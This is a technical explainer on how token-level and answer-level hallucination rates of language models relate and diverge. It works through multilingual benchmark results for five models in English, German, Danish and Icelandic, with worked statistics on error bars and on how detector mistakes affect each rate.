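# Token-level and answer-level hallucination rates, and how they diverge across languages

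## What the two rates count and how they are related

A large language model hallucinates when it writes something fluent and plausible that is false or unsupported by the text it was supposed to work from. Researchers use "hallucination rate" for two different fractions. The token-level rate is the share of generated tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write, that are hallucinated. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain any hallucination. The same set of answers can have a token-level rate of 3% and an answer-level rate of 30%.

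The two rates don't always move together. One model can have a lower hallucination rate than another at the token level but a higher one at the answer level. A model can also seem far worse in another language than in English by one rate, but only slightly worse by the other. Comparisons across languages are especially prone to this because answers differ in length from language to language, and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts some languages into smaller pieces than others.

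### Tokens, spans and detectors

People who check a text for hallucinations usually mark a span, a continuous stretch such as a wrong name or an invented sentence, rather than a single token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined the human annotations in RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries, and found a median span of six to eight tokens, depending on the model that wrote the text. Hallucinated tokens therefore come in runs, which affects the prediction below of how many answers contain one.

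Hallucinated spans are often given as character positions, which must then be converted into token labels. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) flags every token that overlaps a marked span, even partly. The token-level rate also depends on how tightly the spans are drawn. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to hallucinate less, draws them as tightly as possible. In its example, an answer states that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" when only the percentage is wrong, so only "11.4%" is flagged. Flagging the whole claim would count more tokens for the same mistake and raise the token-level rate, but the answer-level rate would not change because the answer contains an error either way.

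Marking by hand is slow and expensive, so large comparisons usually rely on a detector, a second model that labels each token as hallucinated or not. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) trained a detector that reads a Wikipedia article followed by a model's answer and classifies each token of the answer as inside or outside a hallucinated span. Classifying the whole answer requires a rule for combining the token results. *CORTEX* (2026), a detector for answers that a model writes from retrieved documents, gives each answer the highest score among its tokens. With a fixed cut-off, this flags any answer that has at least one flagged token, which is what "flagged answer" means from here on. Detectors make mistakes, so a flagged token is not always a hallucinated one, but the arithmetic below holds whether or not the flags are right.

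A faithfulness hallucination departs from a text the model was given, while a factuality hallucination is false about the world. Thoresen and Smart illustrate the first with a summary that adds a claim not found in the original passage on climate change, and the second with a model that places the Eiffel Tower in London. An output can fail one test and pass the other, because *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source, regardless of whether the output is true. For example, a summary that copies the wrong year for a battle from its source is faithful but false. Silently correcting the year would make the summary true but unfaithful. Checking faithfulness requires only the source, whereas checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align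 with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes in its review of definitions. The same formulas apply to both kinds because both produce flagged tokens and flagged answers, but the rate for one kind can't be inferred from the rate for the other.

### Three fractions

Suppose a model gives N answers. Answer i has nᵢ tokens, and hᵢ of them carry a flag.

- The token-level rate is T = Σhᵢ / Σnᵢ, all flagged tokens over all generated tokens.
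- The per-answer token share is S = (1/N) × Σ(hᵢ / nᵢ), the flagged fraction of each answer, averaged over the answers.
- The answer-level rate is A = M / N, where M is the number of answers with hᵢ of at least 1.

Thoresen and Smart report T and A for the same answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use T, corrected for the detector's errors. S is easy to mistake for T because both are shares of tokens and they are equal when all answers are the same length. When lengths vary, the two can differ widely, because T gives a 500-token answer 100 times the weight of a 5-token answer, while S weights both equally.

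### From the answer-level rate to the token-level rate

Clean answers add nothing to the numerator of T, so the derivation starts with the flagged ones. Let the M flagged answers average m tokens each, and let all N answers average n tokens. Write d for the flagged density, the share of tokens that carry a flag within the flagged answers only, pooled over those answers. The flagged answers contain M × m tokens between them, and M × m × d of these carry a flag. The model generated N × n tokens in total. Dividing the one by the other gives

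T = (M × m × d) / (N × n) = (M / N) × (m / n) × d

The first factor is A. The second, the mean length of flagged answers over the mean length of all answers, can go by the letter L. So

T = A × L × d

The token-level rate depends on how often an answer contains an error, how long the faulty answers are compared with the rest, and how much of a faulty answer is wrong. This follows from how the rates are defined and requires no assumption about how errors arise.

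The last factor can be very small. Li and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from supplied evidence, and found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average (a per-answer share, S), with a median of 1.87%. In their main test on the same benchmark, only 34.6% of the untrained model's responses were free of hallucinated claims, so 65.4% had at least one. A similar identity holds for S, which equals A times the average flagged share among flagged answers. Dividing 2.77 by 65.4 puts that average near 4%. This figure is rough because the 2.77% comes from a pilot study and may rest on a different sample, but most answers contained an error even though only a small part of their text was hallucinated.

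The per-answer share (S) can never exceed the answer-level rate (A). An answer with no flagged tokens adds 0 to the sums used to calculate both, while a flagged answer adds 1 to the sum for A and at most 1 to the sum for S. The two are equal only when every token in every flagged answer is flagged.

Unlike the per-answer share, T can exceed A, because L can be larger than 1. If a model writes nine clean answers of 5 tokens each and one answer of 55 tokens, 50 of them flagged, then 50 of its 100 tokens are flagged, so T is 50% while A is 10%. In the identity, L is 55 / 10 = 5.5 and d is 50 / 55, or about 0.91, so T is 0.10 × 5.5 × 0.91, or about 0.50. The per-answer share for the same ten answers is 9.1%.

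The token-level rate (T) exceeds the answer-level rate (A) exactly when L × d is greater than 1, where L is the average length of flagged answers divided by the average length of all answers, and d is the share of tokens in flagged answers that are hallucinated. If d is 4%, flagged answers would have to be more than 25 times as long as the average answer, which will hardly ever happen with long-form text. With one-line answers, the error may be the whole answer, so d is close to 1 and T exceeds A even if flagged answers are only modestly longer than average.

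A also has an upper limit of T × n, because every flagged answer has at least one flagged token. If all answers have 50 tokens and T is 2%, A can be anywhere from 2% (two answers in a hundred are wrong throughout) to 100% (every answer has one wrong token). Without some knowledge of density, we can infer very little about the answer-level rate from the token-level rate.

### Two models that swap places

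Models X and Y each give 100 answers of 50 tokens.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 10 | 30 |
| Flagged tokens in each flagged answer | 25 | 5 |
| Flagged tokens in total, out of 5,000 | 250 | 150 |
| Token-level rate T | 5% | 3% |
| Answer-level rate A | 10% | 30% |
| Flagged density d | 50% | 10% |

Y is the better model by the token-level rate, but X is better by the answer-level rate. All answers have the same length, so L is 1 for both models. X has a third as many flagged answers as Y but five times the density, so its token-level rate is higher. In general, the two rates rank a pair of models differently whenever the model with the lower A has the higher L × d, by a larger factor than the one separating their A values. This also happens in real data, such as Thoresen and Smart's Icelandic results, where one model comes first by T and another by A.

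X usually answers correctly but occasionally gets half an answer wrong. Y puts a wrong date or name in almost a third of its answers, and each error is five tokens long, a little under the median span that Snel and Oh measured. Which model is worse depends on what the reader wants to know. T, the token-level rate, measures how much of the text is wrong, which matters to an editor who has to find and cut the wrong passages or to someone assembling a large body of machine-written text. A, the answer-level rate, measures how often an answer contains any error. This matters more to someone who asks one question and acts on the reply, so X is the safer choice for them.

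Neither rate measures harm. A wrong drug dose may take up only two tokens, so it adds far less to the token-level rate T than a rambling paragraph about a film that never existed. Both errors count equally in the answer-level rate A. Li and colleagues object to training models on a yes-or-no verdict per response for the same reason, because an answer with a few wrong tokens gets the same penalty as a badly hallucinated one.

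Now let X and Y be a single model answering in two languages. In the second language its answer-level rate is three times as high and its token-level rate is 40% lower. Dividing the identity for one language by the identity for the other shows what has to hold for the two rates to agree:

T₂ / T₁ = (A₂ / A₁) × (L₂ / L₁) × (d₂ / d₁)

The gap between the languages is the same on both rates only if L × d is the same in both languages, which it need not be. A model may make short errors in a language it handles well and invent whole passages in one it handles badly, which makes the token-level gap wider than the answer-level gap. If it instead makes similar short errors throughout its answers in both languages but writes longer answers in the second, the answer-level gap will be wider.

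### Longer answers and the chance of an error

That second case deserves a closer look, because it can arise without the model being any less reliable. Suppose each sentence has a chance q of containing a hallucination, and an answer has k sentences. The answer is clean only if every sentence is clean. If errors strike sentences independently, the probability of that is (1 − q) multiplied by itself k times, so

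A = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The table is based on three assumptions: q is 2%, sentences are equally long, and 40% of the tokens in a faulty sentence are flagged.

| Sentences per answer | A | T | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 40% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The model is equally reliable in every row. T stays constant, while A rises from 2% to 64% and the density falls enough to preserve the identity. Comparing answer-level rates therefore makes the model or language with shorter answers look better.

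The same formula appears in a debate about whether language models can manage long outputs at all. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun: if each token has a 1% chance of error, a 100-token output is entirely right only about 37% of the time. For a task of many steps, the formula assumes that the chance of error is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "only a baseline", because dependence between errors can make the true figure much higher or lower.

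The independence assumption is badly wrong when the unit is a token. With X's token-level rate of 5% and 50 tokens per answer, the formula predicts that 92% of answers will contain a flagged token, but only 10% do. For Y, it predicts 78%, and the true figure is 30%. Flagged tokens cluster in spans, so they affect far fewer answers than they would if they were scattered at random. Sentences are a better unit because a typical span fits inside one.

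Errors can still cluster in whole answers, which makes A rise more slowly as answers get longer. Suppose one question in ten is hard, each sentence has a 20% chance of error on hard questions, and the model makes no errors on the rest. The average is still 2% per sentence, and T is the same as before, but A is now 6.7% at 5 sentences and 9.9% at 20, and it cannot exceed 10% at any length. Whatever the pattern of dependence, A lies between q (all the sentences of an answer go wrong together or not at all) and k × q (no answer ever has two errors). For 20 sentences at 2%, the range is 2% to 40%, and the 33% figure for independent errors is near the top.

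An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that real errors cluster. They sampled eight responses to each question, and 94.7% of these groups contained at least one hallucinated response. If 65% of responses are faulty and the faults are independent, 99.98% of groups should contain one. The pilot sample may have been easier than the test, but independent faults would produce 94.7% only if the rate per response were as low as 31%. It is more likely that some questions are easy and the model repeatedly gets them right. The sentences in a single answer also share a question, so errors should cluster within answers for the same reason.

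Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether one error in an answer makes others more likely. They had GPT-4o write biographies, split each one into short factual statements, and checked every statement against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google. An error in one statement made an error in the next only slightly more likely (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no effect beyond that. They also replaced the opening sentence with a false version, for instance by changing a birth date, and had the model continue from there. The rest of the biography was as accurate as before, at 91.2% against 90.8%. These results suggest that errors are nearly independent, but the correlation measures each error against the average for its own biography. This removes any difference in accuracy between biographies of famous and obscure people,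 which is the kind of clustering in the hard-question example.

Results on another task suggest the opposite. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more new ones the models made, although models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Keeping a running sum is very different from writing a biography, since each new total depends on the last, so the evidence from Zhao and colleagues is more relevant to hallucination in prose.

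The same biographies do violate the other assumption, that q is constant. The share of correct statements fell from about 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and fills the remaining length with less reliable detail. In support, they found that 400 words on one part of a person's life were less accurate than 200 words on each of two parts (86.0% against 88.3% for early life and career). Longer answers therefore raise A both because they contain more statements and because a larger share of them are wrong. The second effect also raises T, so the token-level rate still depends on length, but less than the answer-level rate does.

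At such lengths the answer-level rate also starts to approach 100%. The biographies in the false-opening experiment had about 60 statements after the first sentence, and roughly 9% of them were wrong. If those errors were independent, 99.7% of the biographies would contain at least one. For a model that made half as many errors per statement, the figure would still be 94%.

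## Five models in four languages: the MultiWikiQHalluA benchmark

*MultiWikiQHalluA* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five language models on questions about Wikipedia articles in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. It used a detector to check every token of the answers and reported both token-level and answer-level hallucination rates, including the Icelandic results mentioned above. The models received the article with each question, so the benchmark measures how faithful their answers are to the article. A flagged token is one the detector classified as unsupported by the article.

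### From Wikipedia articles to flagged tokens

The questions come from MultiWikiQA, a reading-comprehension dataset in 306 languages. As Smart explains in *MultiWikiQA* (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote two to ten questions about each article, along with answers that had to appear word for word in the article and be as short as possible. Gemini then rephrased each question without access to the article, so that a system could not find the answer just by matching words. Smart also recruited people on social media to rate the fluency of the questions in 30 languages. The average rating was above "mostly natural" in all 30, including Icelandic.

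Each language's questions come from its own Wikipedia, so the Icelandic questions are not translations of the English ones. Part of any gap in hallucination rates between two languages could therefore come from harder questions or articles rather than the model's command of the language.

To train a detector, Thoresen and Smart needed wrong answers with the errors marked. Following LettuceDetect, a framework for building token-level detectors, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to make a fact, date or number wrong. For each answer, they drew a value between 0 and 1 that set how blatant the error should be, from very subtle to a complete contradiction of the original. The average was 0.2, the upper limit of "very subtle", so most errors were meant to be hard to spot. GPT-5-mini also returned the character positions of its changes, which they converted into token labels with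 the overlap rule described above. This gave them 5,000 false answers per language, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, each with a correct counterpart.

In one example from Thoresen and Smart, the question asks when the bus company Stagecoach stopped running in Norfolk. The correct answer is "April 2018" and the false one is "June 2019", with both words flagged. In another, about an award nomination for a *Star Trek* film, "Saturn Award" became "Golden Globe Award in 1984", and every word except "Award" is flagged. The flagged share is 100% for the date and 80% for the award, compared with roughly 4% in the long financial answers that Li and colleagues studied.

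Thoresen and Smart then trained a separate classifier for each language. They started from mmBERT-small, a multilingual model with 140 million parameters, which did better than the alternatives they tried. The Danish and German classifiers were about 91% accurate. They published no scores for English or Icelandic, so readers can't tell how many of the flags in Icelandic, the language with the highest rates, are false positives.

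### Both rates for the same answers

Each model answered 1,000 test questions per language. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Alibaba makes Qwen and Google makes Gemma. The company Deep Cogito built its two models on Qwen and on Meta's Llama. The table gives the token-level rate T and the answer-level rate A from Thoresen and Smart, and the ratio T/A, calculated from the rounded figures.

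| Language | | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Cogito-Qwen-32B | Cogito-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | T | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| | A | 7% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| | T/A | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| German | T | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| | A | 17% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| | T/A | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Danish | T | 17% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
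| | A | 52% | 12% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| | T/A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Icelandic | T | 36% | 17% | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| | A | 60% | 26% | 27% | 18% | 19% |
| | T/A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

For every model, the token-level and answer-level hallucination rates are both lowest in English and rise through German and Danish to Icelandic. Qwen3-0.6B, by far the smallest model, has the highest rate in every language by either measure.

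Since T = A × L × d, the ratio T/A equals L × d, the relative length of the flagged answers times their flagged density. This ratio is between 0.6 and 0.9 in fourteen of the twenty model-language pairs. It is far higher than in long-form text, as expected for such short answers.

On Icelandic, Cogito-Qwen-32B's token-level and answer-level rates are both 18%, so L × d is about 1. Since d can't exceed 1, L must be at least about 1, so the model's flagged answers are on average no shorter than its answers in general. They may be of average length with every token flagged, or 25% longer than average with 80% of their tokens flagged. The two rates can't distinguish these cases because they determine only the product of L and d.

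Qwen3-0.6B on Danish is at the other extreme, with 17% of tokens and 52% of answers flagged as hallucinated. If the flagged answers are of average length, about a third of their tokens are flagged.

A model's phrasing could produce such a low ratio. Suppose one model answers the Stagecoach question with "June 2019" and another with "Stagecoach stopped running in Norfolk in June 2019". Both make the same mistake, but 100% of the words are flagged in the short answer and only 25% in the sentence. A model that often repeats the question in its answer will therefore have a lower token-level rate without being any more accurate. Qwen3-0.6B may do this more often in Danish than in other languages, though the two rates alone can't confirm it.

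Rounding makes some of these ratios nearly meaningless. A published 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the English ratio of 1.00 for Cogito-Qwen-32B could be as low as 0.33 or as high as 3. Rounding affects ratios of larger percentages less. The same model's Icelandic ratio must lie between 0.95 and 1.06, and the Danish ratio for Qwen3-0.6B between 0.31 and 0.34.

### How much worse is Icelandic?

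By tokens, Qwen3-0.6B is about twice as bad in Icelandic as in Danish (36% against 17%). By answers, it is only slightly worse (60% against 52%). The identity splits the token-level gap into two factors:

36 / 17 = (60 / 52) × (0.60 / 0.33), or about 2.1 = 1.15 × 1.8

Flagged answers are 15% more common in Icelandic than in Danish, and L × d is 80% higher. A single question to this model is therefore almost as likely to get a faulty answer in Danish as in Icelandic, but across all the answers, the share of text flagged is twice as large in Icelandic.

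Between German and Danish, the answer-level rate triples, from 17% to 52%, while the token-level rate less than doubles, from 9% to 17%. Between Danish and Icelandic, the answer-level rate rises by only 8 points, while the token-level rate rises by 19. The model's performance therefore worsens most between German and Danish when measured by answer, but between Danish and Icelandic when measured by token.

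The four larger models do not show this disagreement. From Danish to Icelandic, their token-level rates rise by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 and their answer-level rates by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4. The disagreement comes from one unusual result, Qwen3-0.6B on Danish, where many answers contain an error but L × d is exceptionally low.

The way we measure the gap between languages also affects whether it is wider for tokens or for answers. The next table shows the Icelandic rate minus the English rate, then the Icelandic rate divided by the English rate.

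| Model | T, difference in points | A, difference in points | T, ratio | A, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33 | 53 | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 24 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 24 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 17 | 17 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 13 | 16 | 7.5 | 6.3 |

Measured in percentage points, the gap between languages is wider at the answer level than at the token level for four of the five models and equal for the fifth. Measured as a ratio, it is wider at the token level for the same four. The larger models' ratios depend heavily on rounding because their English rates are only 1% to 3%. For Qwen3-0.6B, however, the token-level ratio is at least 10.1 and the answer-level ratio at most 9.3, even allowing for rounding.

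Percentage-point gaps are a poor way to compare the two rates because the answer-level rate is nearly always larger. If L × d were 0.5 in both languages, each answer-level rate would be double the token-level rate, and the gap between the languages would double too, even though the model's errors had the same form in both. Ratios avoid this problem, but a rate can't exceed 100%, so an answer-level rate already at 60% has little room to grow. Odds, the number of flagged items per clean one, have no ceiling. For Qwen3-0.6B, they are about 18 times as high in Icelandic as in English by tokens and 20 times as high by answers, a difference that could come from rounding. The gap between English and Icelandic is therefore clearly wider at the answer level only when measured in percentage points.

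Thoresen and Smart conclude that lower-resource languages tend to have higher hallucination rates, but caution that differences in tokenization could affect the token-level comparison. Four languages are also very few for a general conclusion. In a study of 30 languages, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between token-level rates and a language's presence online.

### Which model is best on Icelandic?

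On Icelandic, Cogito-Llama-70B has the lowest token-level hallucination rate, at 15% against 18% for Cogito-Qwen-32B. Cogito-Qwen-32B has the lowest answer-level rate, at 18% against 19% for Cogito-Llama-70B. The rankings differ because the L × d term in the identity is 1.00 for Cogito-Qwen-32B and 0.79 for Cogito-Llama-70B, which more than offsets Cogito-Qwen-32B's slightly lower answer-level rate.

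One percentage point is only ten answers out of 1,000, and a different set of questions might have produced a different order. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error, which measures how much a rate would typically vary from one such sample to another, is then

SE(A) = √(A × (1 − A) / N)

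The standard error of an 18% rate over 1,000 answers is 1.2 points, and for 19% it is nearly the same. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval for Cogito-Qwen-32B's advantage therefore runs from −2.4 to 4.4 points, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

Since both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison can be more precise, because it removes the variation caused by some questions being hard for both models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an answer contains a flag. The test ignores questions on which both answers are flagged or both are clean. If the models are equally good, each should have the only flagged answer on about half of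 the remaining questions. The difference between the two models' counts, divided by the square root of their sum, gives a score z, which must reach about 2 to be significant at the 5% level.

If both Cogito models have flagged answers on the same 100 questions, Cogito-Qwen-32B has another 80 of its own and Cogito-Llama-70B another 90, so z = 10 / √170, or 0.77. A ten-answer difference would be significant only if the models disagreed on at most 26 questions, split 18 to 8. That would be very little disagreement for two models that each have more than 170 flagged answers. The unrounded rates could be almost two points apart, but with 170 disagreements even that gap would give a z of only about 1.5, which is still not significant.

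A larger benchmark could settle the matter, but it would have to be much larger. Kotawala gives a formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the 5% level:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a question. With 170 disagreements per 1,000 questions, σ² is about 0.17, and detecting a one-point gap takes about 13,300 questions with pairing and about 23,700 without. MultiWikiQA has at most 5,000 per language. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

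Qwen3-14B is a better example of the two rates disagreeing. On Icelandic, its token-level rate is about the same as Cogito-Qwen-32B's (17% against 18%), but many more of its answers are flagged (26% against 18%). The eight-point gap is more than four standard errors, even without pairing. Judged by token-level rates alone, the two models would seem equally reliable.

### Error bars for the token-level rate

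The three-point gap in T between the Cogito models is harder to assess because tokens in the same answer are not separate pieces of evidence, so we can't simply replace the number of answers with the number of tokens in the formula for A. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers of five tokens each, 180 of them wrong throughout and the rest entirely correct. T is 18%, and treating the 5,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 points. But once we know whether one token in an answer is wrong, the other four add no information. The standard error should therefore be based on the 1,000 sampled questions, which gives 1.2 points.

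The general rule for clusters of equal size, as Anglin explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), is that the variance increases by a factor of

1 + ρ × (B − 1)

B is the number of items in a cluster, which here means the number of tokens in an answer. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the example, ρ is 1 and B is 5, so the variance is five times as large and the standard error is 2.2 times as large. When answers are only partly wrong, ρ is lower, so the correction is smaller.

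Real answers also vary in length. T is a ratio of two totals, flagged tokens and all tokens, and both change when the questions change. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, derive an approximate variance for such ratios, which Microsoft uses in its online experiments. For the token-level rate, with n as the mean number of tokens per answer, their formula becomes

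SE(T) ≈ SD(hᵢ − T × nᵢ) / (n × √N)

SD is the standard deviation over the answers. The term in brackets is the number of flagged tokens in an answer minus the number expected for its length at the average rate. This term can be very large for very long answers, so a few of them can make T uncertain while barely affecting the standard error of A.

Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 clusters whose average sizes ranged from 2 to 30 observations. The true standard error of the overall average was 0.0090. Their formula gave 0.0091, while treating all observations as independent gave 0.0052. They also tried a mixed-effects model, a standard statistical method for grouped data. It estimated the average at 0.547 when the true value was 0.667, because it gave small clusters the same weight as large ones. On hallucination data, it would similarly produce something close to the per-answer token share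 S instead of T.

If all answers had the same length, the standard error of T would be at most roughly 1.1 points for Cogito-Llama-70B and 1.2 for Cogito-Qwen-32B, reaching those values if every flagged answer were wrong throughout. The three-point gap between the models would then be at least 1.8 standard errors before pairing, and pairing would probably make it clearer. The token-level lead of Cogito-Llama-70B is therefore better supported than the answer-level lead of Cogito-Qwen-32B, although large differences in answer length could weaken that support.

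Anyone with the individual answers can avoid these assumptions by using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. To compare two models in one language:

1. For each question, record how many tokens each model's answer has and how many of them are flagged.
2. Draw 1,000 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep both models' complete answers to every question drawn.
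3. Calculate T and A for both models from this sample, then the difference between the models on each rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling whole answers preserves the dependence between their tokens, and keeping both models' answers together makes the comparison paired. T still isn't an average over answers, because clustering changes the resampling unit but not the weighting, as *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) notes for a similar procedure. Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average such as A, but here the same draws provide intervals for both rates. The draws also show how often T favours one model while A favours the other, which directly tests the Icelandic reversal.

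A paired test for T is also possible. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a permutation test that randomly reverses the difference between two models on each question. The equivalent for T is to repeatedly swap the models' complete answers on about half of the questions, chosen at random, and recalculate the gap each time. If the swaps rarely produce a gap as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

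Comparisons between languages can't be paired because the questions are different, so the bootstrap has to draw from each language separately. Qwen3-0.6B's eight-point answer-level gap between Danish and Icelandic has a standard error of 2.2 points, giving an interval of about 4 to 12 points. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to sampling alone.

Errors on questions about the same article may also be correlated, for instance because the article is long or confusing, and in that case the bootstrap should resample whole articles. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test but raised it by only 10% on another. The effect is probably modest here. If the test set included all five questions about each article, and their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would rise by 40% and the standard error from 1.2 to 1.4 points.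 If the 1,000 test questions were instead a random fifth of the 5,000, each would share its article with 0.8 others on average, and the variance would rise by only about 8%.

The English rates need careful interpretation because they are so close to zero. Anglin found that the textbook confidence interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for very high or low rates, especially in small samples. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, is more reliable. For ten flagged answers out of 1,000, it runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, compared with 0.4% to 1.6% for the textbook interval.

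Five models form ten pairs in each language, which makes 80 comparisons over four languages and two rates. Even if all the models were equally good, about four of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. With the simplest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, a gap would have to be about 3.4 standard errors wide to be significant. The Icelandic answer-level gap between Qwen3-14B and Cogito-Qwen-32B is 4.3 standard errors wide, so it remains significant. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only the total scores were public, so the test was unpaired, and a paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison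 on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) accounts for both pairing and multiple comparisons by fitting a single statistical model to all the scores.

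## How detector mistakes enter each rate: RAGTruth and LettuceDetect

Asking more questions narrows the error bars but doesn't make the detector more accurate. Its mistakes affect the two rates differently. A detector that wrongly flags one correct token in a thousand barely changes the token-level rate, but it can flag a quarter of correct answers if each is 300 tokens long.

### Errors marked by hand

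English detectors usually learn from the errors marked in *RAGTruth*. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built this dataset by giving six language models three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, describing restaurants and bars from business data, and summarising news. Each model answered the same 2,965 prompts, producing 17,790 answers in total, with an average length of 131 words. Two annotators marked the hallucinated spans in every answer, and a third review settled large differences. The annotators marked anything the source did not support, even if it was probably true, so RAGTruth measures faithfulness to the source.

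| Model | Answers with a hallucination | Share of answers | Hallucinated spans | Spans per hallucinated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 401 | 13.5% | 533 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 406 | 13.7% | 485 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1,395 | 47.0% | 2,608 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,677 | 56.6% | 3,799 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,832 | 61.8% | 3,302 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,953 | 65.9% | 3,562 | 1.8 |

Llama-2-13B has 155 fewer faulty answers than Llama-2-7B but about 500 more hallucinated spans. The excess comes entirely from the business descriptions, where the 13B model has 2,803 spans and the 7B model has 1,775. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also rank differently on the two counts, though they differ by only five faulty answers. People marked these spans, so even without a detector, models can rank differently when we count spans instead of faulty answers.

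Overall, 43.1% of the answers contain a hallucination. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) converts the marks into word labels and counts 13,277 continuous hallucinated spans in 2.3 million words, with a mean length of 9.4 words and a median of 5. About 5.4% of the words are therefore hallucinated, roughly an eighth of the answer-level rate.

### From marked spans to flagged answers

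In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a detector on these annotations. They started from ModernBERT, which processes text but does not generate it, and gave it the source passages, the question and the answer as one sequence. They labeled each answer token 1 if it lay in a marked span and 0 otherwise. They left the passages and the question unlabeled, so these served as input, but only errors on answer tokens affected training. They measured token-level performance after each of six passes through the data and kept the best version.

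The trained detector gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated. It flags tokens above 0.5 and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. In one RAGTruth answer, the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, but in the source it splits off the highest 25%. The marked span covers only the words "highest 75%".

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LettuceDetect, uses the one-flag rule described earlier to judge whole answers. A single token scoring 0.51 is therefore enough to flag a 600-token answer in which every other token scores 0.01. Training does not specifically discourage this, because it penalizes a stray flag in a clean answer no more than one alongside a real error, even though only the first changes the answer-level rate.

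### One detector, two scores

Precision (P) is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real hallucinations it flags. Their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), is high only if both are high. Kovács and Recski scored the larger version of LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's test set both by whole answers and by how many characters its flagged spans shared with the spans marked by human annotators.

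| Task | Answer precision | Answer recall | Answer F1 | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 65.9 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 |
| Business descriptions | 90.5 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries | 64.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| All | 80.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |

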